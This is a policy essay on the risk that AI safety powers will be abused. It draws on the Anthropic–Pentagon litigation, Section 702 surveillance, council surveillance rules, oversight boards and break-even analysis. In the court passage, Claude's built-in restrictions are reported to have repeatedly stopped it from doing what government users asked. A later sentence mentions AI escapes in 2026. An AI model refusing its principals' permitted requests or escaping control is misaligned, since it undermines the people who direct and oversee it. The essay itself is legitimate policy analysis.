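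The technical dispute was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. According to the memo, it could. Records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contain undisputed evidence that it could not, because the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests every new version first. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left a lack of trust as its only objection specific to Anthropic.

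The appeals judges gave the worry about future versions more weight. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of them stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable such models are. In the ruling, the judges wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever, and Anthropic would shape each new one through training. The judges held that good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law, because its definition depends on what a company does, not why. They left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

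The courts also differed on procedure. Lin found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the blacklisting, which would have let it correct the mistake about remote access. Lin also found nothing in the file to show what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The appeals court accepted that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic afterwards. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every contractor.

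Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so Henderson read it to mean deliberate subversion by deception, which does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors.

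The two rulings can both stand, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Neither is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

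### How much the case proves

Repurposing can be lawful, so the appeals court's decision doesn't settle whether this was repurposing. The counting rule depends on what a law's sponsors said it was for. The Senate report behind the 2010 law dealt with attacks on military networks through a globalised supply chain, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions listed foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Using that law against an American company over the terms of a contract was repurposing by any reasonable count. The 2018 designation is harder to classify. Henderson relied on legislative history to argue that Congress had malicious actors in mind, but a supplier's ability to decide what military software will refuse to do is at least a related concern.

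The case is weaker evidence about AI safety powers. The Pentagon used a purchasing power meant to protect the government's own systems, and it wanted fewer restrictions on an AI model, not more. The philosopher Gregory's essay on the dispute, *From oversight to coercion*, concludes that safety regulations become tools of coercion under authoritarian governments. That may be true, but the dispute involved no safety regulation. The government did use a security law against an AI company, though, and a minister who could block that company's models would have at least as much leverage over it.

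Civilian agencies' response to Trump's post on 27 February is also relevant to the idea of giving AI safety powers to a civilian department instead of the military or intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, which would hold the shutdown power under the Kill Switch bill, blocked its staff from using Anthropic's tools. Offices of the Commerce Department, which in June ordered the company to cut off foreign users, removed its products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, formally an independent agency, refused a request to use Claude the day after the post. Obeying an instruction to stop buying a product is much less serious than abusing a shutdown power. But a civilian agency's good record is less reassuring if no president was asking for anything improper at the time.

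An analyst can turn these judgements into numbers. Suppose the base rate gives a 16% chance that officials would repurpose a new AI safety power within ten years. A reader persuaded by Lin might think an episode like this three times as likely under a government that would repurpose the power as under one that wouldn't. That raises the estimate to 36%. A reader persuaded by the appeals court might think it only 1.5 times as likely, which gives 22%. On either reading, one case leaves the estimate far from certainty.

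### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. Neither institute could compel a company to do anything. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the department also asked it to assess rival countries' AI systems and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

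Most of these changes were ordinary policy. Elected governments announced them openly and transferred no coercive power. Dropping the work on bias narrowed the British institute's purpose, which is the reverse of function creep, and its work on crime committed with AI is close to what it already studied. The American centre's task of protecting companies from foreign rules fits its original purpose less well. A body that tests American models and also defends their makers abroad has a reason to play down the problems it finds. This conflict of interest threatens the benefit of testing more than it increases the risk of abuse.

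The changes also show that a body's record can soon stop being relevant. A legislature that had studied the two institutes in 2024 and decided to trust them would have seen one's mission change within 15 months of its announcement and the other's within 19. But at least part of the technical record carried over, since in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described security flaws that the renamed bodies had helped them find.

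### Bodies with no record

A new AI regulator would have no record, and an established agency given a new power may have little relevant record. The FBI had used national security letters for years before 2001, but that record could hardly have shown what would happen once all its field offices could issue them.

If the body has no record, an analyst has to start from how similar bodies have behaved and adjust for what is known about this one, such as which department it sits in, who appoints its head and where its staff come from. For example, a regulator that drew most of its staff from an intelligence agency would take on some of that agency's habits.

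The body can then build a record, though for some powers this would take a very long time. If auditors check n uses of a power at random and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below roughly 3/n, provided n is not tiny. After 30 clean inspections they can rule out a rate above about 10%, and after 300 they can rule out one above about 1%. A regulator that inspects data centres every week could reach 30 inspections within a year. Emergency shutdowns should be rare, and after three clean ones the violation rate could still be as high as 63%. For a shutdown power, the legislature will have to rely mainly on evidence from other bodies and other powers.

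### Offices and their future holders

Some critics would object to all of this evidence because a law gives a power to an office, and nobody knows who will hold that office later. A legislator who votes for the power because they trust the present minister also gives it to that minister's successors, including any the legislator wouldn't have trusted with it.

This is a good reason not to rely on the character of the people now in charge, whether one trusts or distrusts them. The current American administration's term ends in January 2029, so it would hold a power granted in January 2027 for only two of the first ten years. Suppose the chance of a first serious abuse is 5% a year under this administration and averages 1% a year under its successors. The chance over ten years is then about 17%, compared with 40% if the 5% rate applied throughout and just under 10% if the 1% rate did. A critic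 who relies only on the events of February 2026 has evidence mostly about the first two years, though officials would also set the precedents for using the power in those years.

The base rate is the best guide for the later years, since it comes from many governments, good and bad. The objection can't justify refusal by itself, because it applies equally to armies, police forces and tax offices. It is stronger against a power that one person could use within hours than against one that needs a large staff. A new minister can sign a shutdown order on the first day in office, but could misuse a testing programme only if many existing inspectors cooperated.

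## Do safeguards keep a power to its original purpose?

A legislature can limit what future officials may do with a power, even though it can't choose who those officials will be. Advocates of a new power usually promise safeguards, such as a judge approving each order, auditors reading the files, or the law expiring in three years. They are predicting that each safeguard will make misuse less frequent and that it will still be working when an official is tempted to misuse the power.

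The best test of the first prediction is to count how often officials use a power before and after a safeguard takes effect, then compare the change with that among officials the safeguard didn't cover. Official figures on British councils and the FBI allow a rough version of this test.

### Council surveillance and the magistrates

In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 let councils carry out directed surveillance, which means secretly watching particular people, for example by following them or filming a street. After complaints that councils were using it against trivial offences, the government restricted the power in November 2012. In England and Wales, a magistrate must now approve each operation. The suspected crime must also carry a maximum prison sentence of at least six months, unless it involves selling alcohol or tobacco to children.

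Councils now use the power rarely. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees it, estimated about 310 council authorisations for 2017 and counted 318 for 2018. Its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* revises the 2018 figure to 309 and gives 327 for 2019. That is less than one authorisation a year for the average council, and the figures for those three years show no sign of councils returning to heavier use.

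Magistrates may not deserve all the credit for the fall in councils' use of directed surveillance. Over the decade to 2017, police and other law enforcement bodies also cut their use, from about 20,000 authorisations a year to 5,989. The 2012 rules did not cover these bodies, so something else caused that 70% fall. If councils had followed the same trend, their 310 authorisations in 2017 would imply about 1,040 a decade earlier, so the new rules deserve credit only if councils started from a higher number. The commissioner's ten-year chart can't show whether they did, because it combines councils with other public bodies outside law enforcement. Authorisation counts also leave out any surveillance that officers carry out without seeking authorisation.

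The sentence threshold is easier to defend as a safeguard than magistrates' approval, even without a good baseline. An officer can look up the maximum sentence for an offence, and if it is too short, the operation is ineligible, whatever the arguments for it. Anthropic's proposed blocking law has one such limit, a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Its test of "significant risk of catastrophic harm" leaves much more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

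### FBI searches for Americans

The NSA collects foreigners' messages under Section 702, and some of these are to or from Americans. FBI agents can search part of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address. Critics fear a change of purpose most in this part of the programme, because the searches can use foreign intelligence to investigate people in the United States. The Record reports that agents looked for information about defendants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and the 2020 George Floyd protests, and about a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

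| Year to November | Every search counted | Each search term counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 (incomplete) |
| 2025 | | 7,413 (incomplete) |

The FBI changed its counting method with the 2022 figures, so comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 would slightly exaggerate the fall. The way it counts batch searches matters more. Agents sometimes run a batch of searches with a single justification, and if one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50, so a few large batches can inflate a year's total. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence explains these rules in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

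Most of the decline came before Congress acted. FBI agents usually search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 those searches included Section 702 data unless agents opted out. The FBI then required them to opt in. Searches of the data fell 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Large batches of searches may explain some of the drop, but many agents had evidently been searching the data unintentionally. The new default probably reduced searches more than any of the later approvals and audits.

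The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act wrote the new default into law in April 2024. It also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit the search within 180 days. The act bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, which directly limits repurposing. Reported searches for Americans fell by 90% in 2024, and the auditors found that 98.66% of searches in the act's first year followed the rules.

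But the auditors could check only what the FBI had logged. In August 2024 the Justice Department learned of a filter tool that let agents pick from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. Just Security explains that the FBI had not counted this as searching, so agents probably skipped the required approvals and written reasons, and nobody audited the results. The department had no historical data to check them later. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes the tool more mildly, as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search. Goitein (2026), who wants Congress to require warrants, testified that the number of these searches and the rate of violations remain unknown.

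Goitein is right about that, but a real decline still seems likely. Agents would have had to run more than 50,000 unlogged searches in 2024 to match the 2023 total, and they may have been using the tool in 2023 too. The compliance rate is more doubtful than the trend, because unlogged searches are the most likely to break the rules.

The problem did not end with that tool. In a 2026 ruling, the court that supervises Section 702 ordered the agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, The American Prospect (2026) reported, citing government talking points obtained by The New York Times. The 2024 act set a 180-day deadline for reviewing the court's important opinions for release. Baratta found in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) that the ruling was still secret almost two weeks after that deadline.

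The number of searches does not show whether agents kept to the programme's purpose. ODNI records no case from 2023 to 2025 in which the FBI opened an ordinary criminal investigation of an American because of Section 702 data. Congress had defined that category years earlier, and the zeros are as reassuring as the FBI's own records can be. But searches related to politicians, the media, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, while the reported total rose by only a third. Some of these searches may have been meant to protect the people concerned, but the total can fall or stay flat even when agents start searching for different kinds of people.

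### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes officials defend a power again before it expires, and American officials have usually succeeded. The Patriot Act of 2001 set an expiry date for 16 of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related power from 2004, until all three lapsed in March 2020. Even then, the government could keep using them in existing investigations. Congress did narrow one of the three in 2015, when an approaching deadline helped force it to replace the NSA's phone records programme.

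Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A renewal can also widen a power, as the 2024 act did when it added drug trafficking to the programme's purposes and broadened the range of companies that must help. The act also tightened the rules on searches, but the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits, thinks it did more to expand surveillance than to restrain it. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House by a single vote. The expiry date gave both reformers and the agencies an opportunity to change the law, since without it there might have been no vote at all.

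The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted two years, to 20 April 2026 (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Congress then extended it to 12 June. A week before that deadline, seven Senate Republicans joined Democrats to defeat another extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). That put Section 702 on course to expire for the first time.

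The dispute over extending Section 702 is weak evidence that sunset clauses catch misuse. Opposition to the extension was bipartisan, as ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) noted, but the deadline also coincided with a fight over who should run the intelligence agencies, as DiMolfetta describes in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026). There was also debate about what a lapse would mean in practice, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. The court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, so collection could plausibly continue under an existing approval.

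A similar deadlock over an AI shutdown power could lower r by leaving a country unprotected because of an unrelated dispute. A legislature could add a grace period of a few months, though repeated grace periods are one way temporary powers become permanent.

### A review board with one member

Independent reviewers are supposed to notice what internal auditors miss or excuse. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a good record of getting its advice adopted. Its *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) found that Congress and the agencies had implemented 18 of its 26 recommendations (69%), and that officials had partly adopted or begun the other eight. The 18 included ten of the 12 recommendations on phone records, six of the ten on Section 702 and two of the four on a presidential directive about signals intelligence.

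The Board's own staff did this scoring. They left out two reports because the assessments were classified, and they gave a small procedural change the same weight as the end of a programme. Outside pressure also contributed. The Board had advised the government to release old opinions of the surveillance court, and the agencies surveyed their files in response to a freedom of information request from the EFF. The agencies found 79 significant opinions and published 73. The EFF sued for the other six and lost, but the government released them in redacted form in August 2022.

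A board that can only give advice is easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member, two short of a quorum. A federal district court ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered reinstatement, but the government appealed. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the appeal was on hold in April 2026 until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies.

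That same month, 18 days before Section 702 was due to expire, the Board published the staff report, which called the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and said the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. Cato dismissed it as a solo publication by the remaining member. This is a little unfair, because a full Board had approved the project in December 2024 and the report's search figures match the official ones. But the Board's 2014 report on phone records included two dissents, which showed readers where the majority's argument was open to challenge, and in 2026 there were no other members to write one. Even if the courts reinstate the dismissed members, they were absent from the debate when Congress most needed them.

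### When the power stays and the limits go

Removing the Board's members required no change to surveillance law. Removals like this are easy to overlook when looking for function creep, because the purpose of the power stays the same. In *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks* (2025), Naarttijärvi describes a slower version of this, called safeguard rollback. A legislature accepts an intrusive power because it comes with strict limits. Officials later argue that the limits stop the power from working, and the legislature gradually weakens them.

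The FBI's search rules may be at the start of such a sequence. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline may be discouraging agents from making proper searches. They also had anecdotal evidence that some agents were reading through the data by hand instead, which is slow and has no obvious privacy benefit. These complaints may well be true, but neither the department nor the FBI had systematically studied why searches had fallen since 2023. Before relaxing the rules, Congress should ask for cases in which an agent dropped a justified search and missed something important, as the Board once asked for cases in which phone records had made a difference.

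Limits can also get stricter. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. It stopped in 2017, and the next year Congress prohibited the practice but left officials a way to restart it. In 2024 Congress removed that option, and the government says it has not resumed the collection.

When estimating q, an analyst should nevertheless allow for the chance that a safeguard will be removed. In the invented example of the two risks, court approval cut the added ten-year risk of serious abuse from four percentage points to two. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade and the legislature drops the requirement after five years, the added risk is three points, and the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Both figures could be higher, since a government that removes a limit often has a use for the power in mind.

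### Limits built into the equipment

Engineers can sometimes make a misuse impossible, which is better than forbidding it. Suppose a regulator wants to know only whether an exported AI chip is still where its buyer said it would be. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip holding the key is less than 300 kilometres away. The exchange contains nothing about what the chip is computing, so an official could not use it to read a customer's data.

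The check still reveals where chips are, and a list of their locations would help a government find the data centres that serve an opposition party, or help an enemy choose what to bomb. The check also stays narrow only as long as nobody changes the chip's built-in software. Whoever can update that software might add a function later, much as American agencies hid listening equipment among the UN inspectors' relays in Iraq. The chip's owner would need to be able to examine updates, and it would help if the chip accepted only updates signed by both the manufacturer and an independent body.

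Procedures can also be built into software. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* is about governments' own use of AI, but several of its proposals would suit AI safety powers. They include comprehensive logs, automatic warnings to an outside body such as a court or a congressional committee, and requiring more than one person to authorise certain actions. For example, a regulator's system could send a court a copy of every demand for information when it sends the demand to a company. Officials using that system could not then keep a demand out of the log by calling it something else.

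Forethought also points out that officials sometimes refuse orders, a safeguard that no statute creates. Several South Korean commanders did so during the constitutional crisis of 2024. A testing programme has this protection as long as it needs many human inspectors, but would lose much of it if AI systems did the inspecting.

### Judging a safeguard before the vote

Legislators have to judge a safeguard before there is any record of how it works. They can start by asking whether it is specific, whether outsiders could see a breach, how hard it would be to remove, and whether its enforcer is independent of the official it restrains. The clauses below are invented, except for the 10²⁵ figure.

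| Test | Weak clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The minister must use the power responsibly | An order applies only to models trained with over 10²⁵ operations and ends after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it |
| Observable | The department keeps its own log | A court automatically receives a copy of every demand |
| Costly to remove | The minister promises restraint in a letter | The power is suspended if the review board loses its quorum |
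| Independent enforcement | An inspector whom the minister can dismiss | A judge with secure tenure, and a right for companies to sue |

The promise in a letter has a precedent. When Congress broadened the range of companies covered by Section 702 in 2024, the attorney general wrote to Senate leaders promising to apply the new definition narrowly. The government told PCLOB that it had kept this promise, but a later attorney general could abandon the policy without asking Congress to change the statute.

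A right to sue does much to restrain shutdown and blocking orders, because AI companies will notice them and can afford to fight them in court. Testing and chip monitoring need both a right to sue and a reviewer who can investigate without waiting for a complaint.

The quorum clause is the hardest to get right. If Section 702 had contained one, the dismissals of January 2025 would have suspended the programme, giving the president a strong reason to appoint replacements quickly. But senators who disliked the power could have kept it suspended by refusing to confirm anyone. For AI, a legislature might suspend chip monitoring when the quorum is lost, since a gap of some months is probably tolerable there. Emergency shutdown orders could remain available, but would still expire within days unless a judge confirmed them.

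## How much danger would a power have to remove to be worth its risks?

No safeguard reduces the chance of abuse to zero, so a legislature must decide how much risk of abuse to accept in return for protection. Comparing that risk directly with the risk of an AI catastrophe requires an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. Break-even analysis is easier because the legislature only has to judge whether that chance is likely to be above or below the level at which the power becomes worthwhile.

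### Three hundred bombings a year

By 2010 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before September 11, 2001, according to Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. They asked how much terrorism there would have to be to justify the increase:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (risk reduction × loss per attack)

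The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing cost roughly $500 million, including business lost during the hunt for the bombers. If $75 billion a year in extra security spending prevents half the losses from attacks like this (a risk reduction of 0.5), it breaks even at $75 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 million), or 300 attacks a year. That number includes every attack that would succeed if there were no security measures at all.

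| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year if spending halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 0.75 (three every four years) |
| Nuclear bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 (one every seven years) |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 (one every 33 years) |

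If the threat consists of bombings, the spending looks excessive. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in twelve years in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and these killed 19 people. Security measures probably stopped some other attacks, but it is hard to believe they stopped 300 Boston-sized ones a year.

The nuclear case is different because the verdict on the budget depends on the chance of an event that has never happened. Someone who thought terrorists would otherwise have a 3% chance each year of destroying part of New York, and that the spending halved it, would have to approve the entire $75 billion without counting any other attack. If they put the chance at one in 10,000, halving it would be worth only $250 million a year. Mueller and Stewart reasonably think the chance is very small, but 54 mostly modest plots are weak evidence about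 it.

Security spending can be justified under this method. The FBI's counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year. If it cut the risk by 90%, which Mueller and Stewart call a generous assumption, one attack like September 11 every 60 years would justify the expense.

The $75 billion figure leaves out nearly $50 billion in other costs, such as time spent in airport queues, and $10 billion spent by private companies. Adding both would raise the threshold from 300 bombings to 540. The figure also excludes any loss of privacy. These omissions make the case against the spending more cautious. Leaving out such harms would be a serious mistake when judging an AI safety power, because a shutdown office might need only a small budget and its main drawback would be the possible abuse.

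### One attack every 130.9 years

American regulators use the method when they can't estimate a security rule's benefits. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, collected examples in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). The Coast Guard calculated that its proposed electronic readers for port workers' identity cards, which would cost $26.5 million a year, would be worthwhile if they prevented one average attack every 130.9 years. The Department of Homeland Security calculated that controls on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be used in bombs, would have to prevent one attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing every 14.1 years.

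The decimal places are misleading because the calculation divides a guessed loss by an estimated cost. The Coast Guard also wrote that its rule would be efficient if it lowered the likelihood of a successful attack by more than 1% each year. That is true only if the Coast Guard meant one percentage point. If the yearly chance of an attack was 2%, a 1% relative cut would remove 0.02 percentage points, but the rule needed to remove about 0.76 points to be efficient.

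Airport body scanners are a closer comparison for AI because people objected to them on privacy grounds. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using them in 2008 and wrote a formal rule only after a court told it to consult the public. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) put the cost at about $205 million a year and estimated that, to justify that cost, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. Its cost summary included $2.6 million a year for passengers' delays but nothing for their privacy. The rule did require software that shows a generic outline instead of the passenger's body, which removes much of the intrusion.

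In comments on the proposed rule, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) had complained that it failed to account for privacy and that TSA kept its analysis of risk reduction secret. The Mercatus Center, a research group that often criticises regulation, saw the analysis as an attempt to justify a decision TSA had already made. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2017), a short unpublished decision, deferring to TSA's judgement on national security without examining the calculations closely.

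TSA could have included privacy without knowing what it was worth. The Justice Department had faced a similar problem when the measurable costs of a rule on wheelchair access to toilets exceeded the measurable benefits. It calculated that one part of the rule would break even if users valued their safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under five cents a visit. Suppose the scanners screen 500 million passengers a year. If the loss of privacy is worth 41 cents to each passenger, the cost of the rule doubles, and the scanners have to prevent attacks twice as often to break even. Sunstein warns that per-use figures can make a large total look trivial, so an agency should publish the total as well.

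The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, would also hold the shutdown power under the Kill Switch bill. Its record of weighing risks is poor. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, report that the department often chose which targets to protect by adding a score out of 80 for vulnerability and consequences to a score out of 20 for likelihood. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80 out of 100. If the department used a similar scale for AI models, it could shut down a model because the imagined disaster was terrible, however unlikely.

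### What the method takes for granted

Sunstein defends break-even analysis mainly because it makes officials state the assumptions under which a rule would be justified, so that others can challenge them and check them later. It works best when officials can at least estimate a minimum or maximum for a benefit. Sunstein concedes that without such limits, the analysis may be little more than a hunch.

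The harm from an AI catastrophe is at least as hard to value as the harm from a financial crisis, for which estimates run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. Sunstein describes a financial regulation that might cost up to $5 billion and would make a crisis less likely. To justify a $5 billion cost, the rule would have to cut the chance of a crisis by more than three percentage points at the lowest estimate of harm, but only by a hundredth of a point at the highest.

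Deterrence is also hard to measure, because an attacker who gives up may leave no evidence of the plan. TSA counted deterrence among the scanners' benefits and cited the argument that a radiation detector at a port could be worthwhile even if it never found a weapon. The formula includes deterred attacks in risk reduction, but it can't show how many there were. Mueller and Stewart doubt that there were many, partly because there were few terrorist plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new security was in place. They also point out that a terrorist deterred by a guarded military base can attack a recruiting office in a city instead. Similarly, a developer may respond to a licensing law by moving a dangerous training run to another country, which should not count as danger removed.

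The amount of risk a measure removes is often assumed rather than measured. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had removed 45% of the terrorist risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. They had little direct evidence for this split. But they were arguing that the spending was excessive, and they chose a figure that favoured the spending, so a lower one would strengthen their conclusion. An advocate of an AI safety power should instead use the lowest figure that tests of the power support.

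*Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014), a reply to Sunstein, raises further problems. Officials may ask only whether the harm will probably exceed the threshold, and overlook that a small chance of a much larger harm can justify a rule. They may also treat the decision as all or nothing. For example, when the Justice Department's standards against prison rape easily passed the break-even test, commentators asked for stricter ones, and the department declined for reasons Farber found dubious.

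Farber's most relevant objection for AI concerns Sunstein's suggestion to use known values as a guide. For example, regulators valued preventing one death at about $9 million, so preventing a nonfatal injury should be worth less. Farber replied that this figure comes from the extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs, and that there is no reason to expect it to limit what a whole society would pay for fairness. It is even less informative about what people would pay to live without fear of their own government. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomed break-even analysis as long as it didn't divert effort from measuring benefits. But nobody is likely to measure the value of liberty soon, so a legislature needs a way to decide without a dollar value.

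### How much abuse is tolerable?

In the invented example of the two risks, the shutdown power could affect a 4% chance of catastrophe over ten years, once the seizure of power by rulers was set aside. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and a serious abuse a loss of 20. Rearranging the inequality gives the largest incremental risk of abuse that the legislature should accept:

tolerable q = (p × r × L − C) ÷ M

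With no running costs, a power that removes 20% of the danger prevents an expected loss of 0.8. Dividing that by 20 gives a tolerable risk of 4%. If the power removes only 5% of the danger, the tolerable risk is 1%. In the example, the added risk of abuse is two percentage points, so the legislature should grant the first power and refuse the second.

Running costs matter more for the weaker power. If they come to 0.1, both limits fall by half a percentage point, which cuts the stronger power's limit by an eighth, to 3.5%, and the weaker power's by half, to 0.5%.

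On the same numbers, if the power raises the risk of abuse by two percentage points and abuse carries a loss of 20, it adds 0.4 to the expected loss. To make up for that, it must lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, a tenth of the original 4%.

A legislator who can't put a price on liberty can solve for M instead. If the power removes 20% of the danger and adds two percentage points to the risk of abuse, the two sides are equal when M is 40. The legislator then has to judge whether a serious abuse would be more or less than two-fifths as bad as the catastrophe. People will still disagree, but many could answer that question without agreeing on what either loss is worth in money.

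Extreme stakes can dominate the formula, as they do in the example of the nuclear bomb at Grand Central. If the catastrophe is human extinction and an analyst sets L at 10,000, the tolerable risk of abuse becomes 400%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the formula implies that the legislature should grant the power even if abuse is certain. But someone who values the long future that highly should also count the worst abuses as more harmful. Suppose one serious abuse in ten leads to a permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction, and the other nine each do 10 units of harm. M is then about 509, and the tolerable risk falls to about 16%.

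### When estimates differ tenfold

The table keeps the original losses of 100 and 20, leaves out running costs and varies the chance of a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe in ten years | Tolerable added abuse risk if the power removes 20% of the danger | The same if it removes 5% | Share of the danger it must remove if it adds a 2% abuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.01% | Impossible |
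| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 2% |

If the chance of catastrophe is ten times higher, the tolerable risk from a power that would prevent it is ten times higher too. Estimates of that chance differ by more than tenfold. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports a study in which a group of sceptics put it at 0.1% and a group of concerned forecasters put it at 25%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. These forecasts predate most of the progress that now worries legislators.

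They also cover a much longer period than the example. If the power added an independent 2% risk of abuse each decade, the chance of at least one abuse by 2100 would be about 14%. Comparing the catastrophe risk up to 2100 with the abuse risk of a single decade would therefore make the power look better than it is, by understating the risk of abuse roughly sevenfold.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

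Some critics think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but extinction by AI has no close precedent. The second is to derive the figure from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements vary enormously.

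A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either in judging their estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that seem compelling only if the risk is high, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

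Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the forecasts is largely right. The escapes of 2026 have since given forecasters some evidence about how a catastrophe might begin, but little about whether it would kill millions of people. The essay's conclusion about policy doesn't follow so easily. A reader commenting on it asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy.

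Break-even analysis makes that reply more specific by showing which disagreements affect the decision. If the power removes 20% of the danger and adds a 2% risk of abuse, it breaks even when the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. Two legislators who put that chance at 4% and 40% should both vote for the power, even though their estimates differ tenfold. If their estimates were 0.4% and 4%, which also differ tenfold, only the second should vote for it. A legislator who thinks 0.4% and 4% are equally likely to be right should use the average, 2.2%, and narrowly support the power. Farber makes this point about small chances of large harms, and it applies equally to uncertain estimates of abuse.

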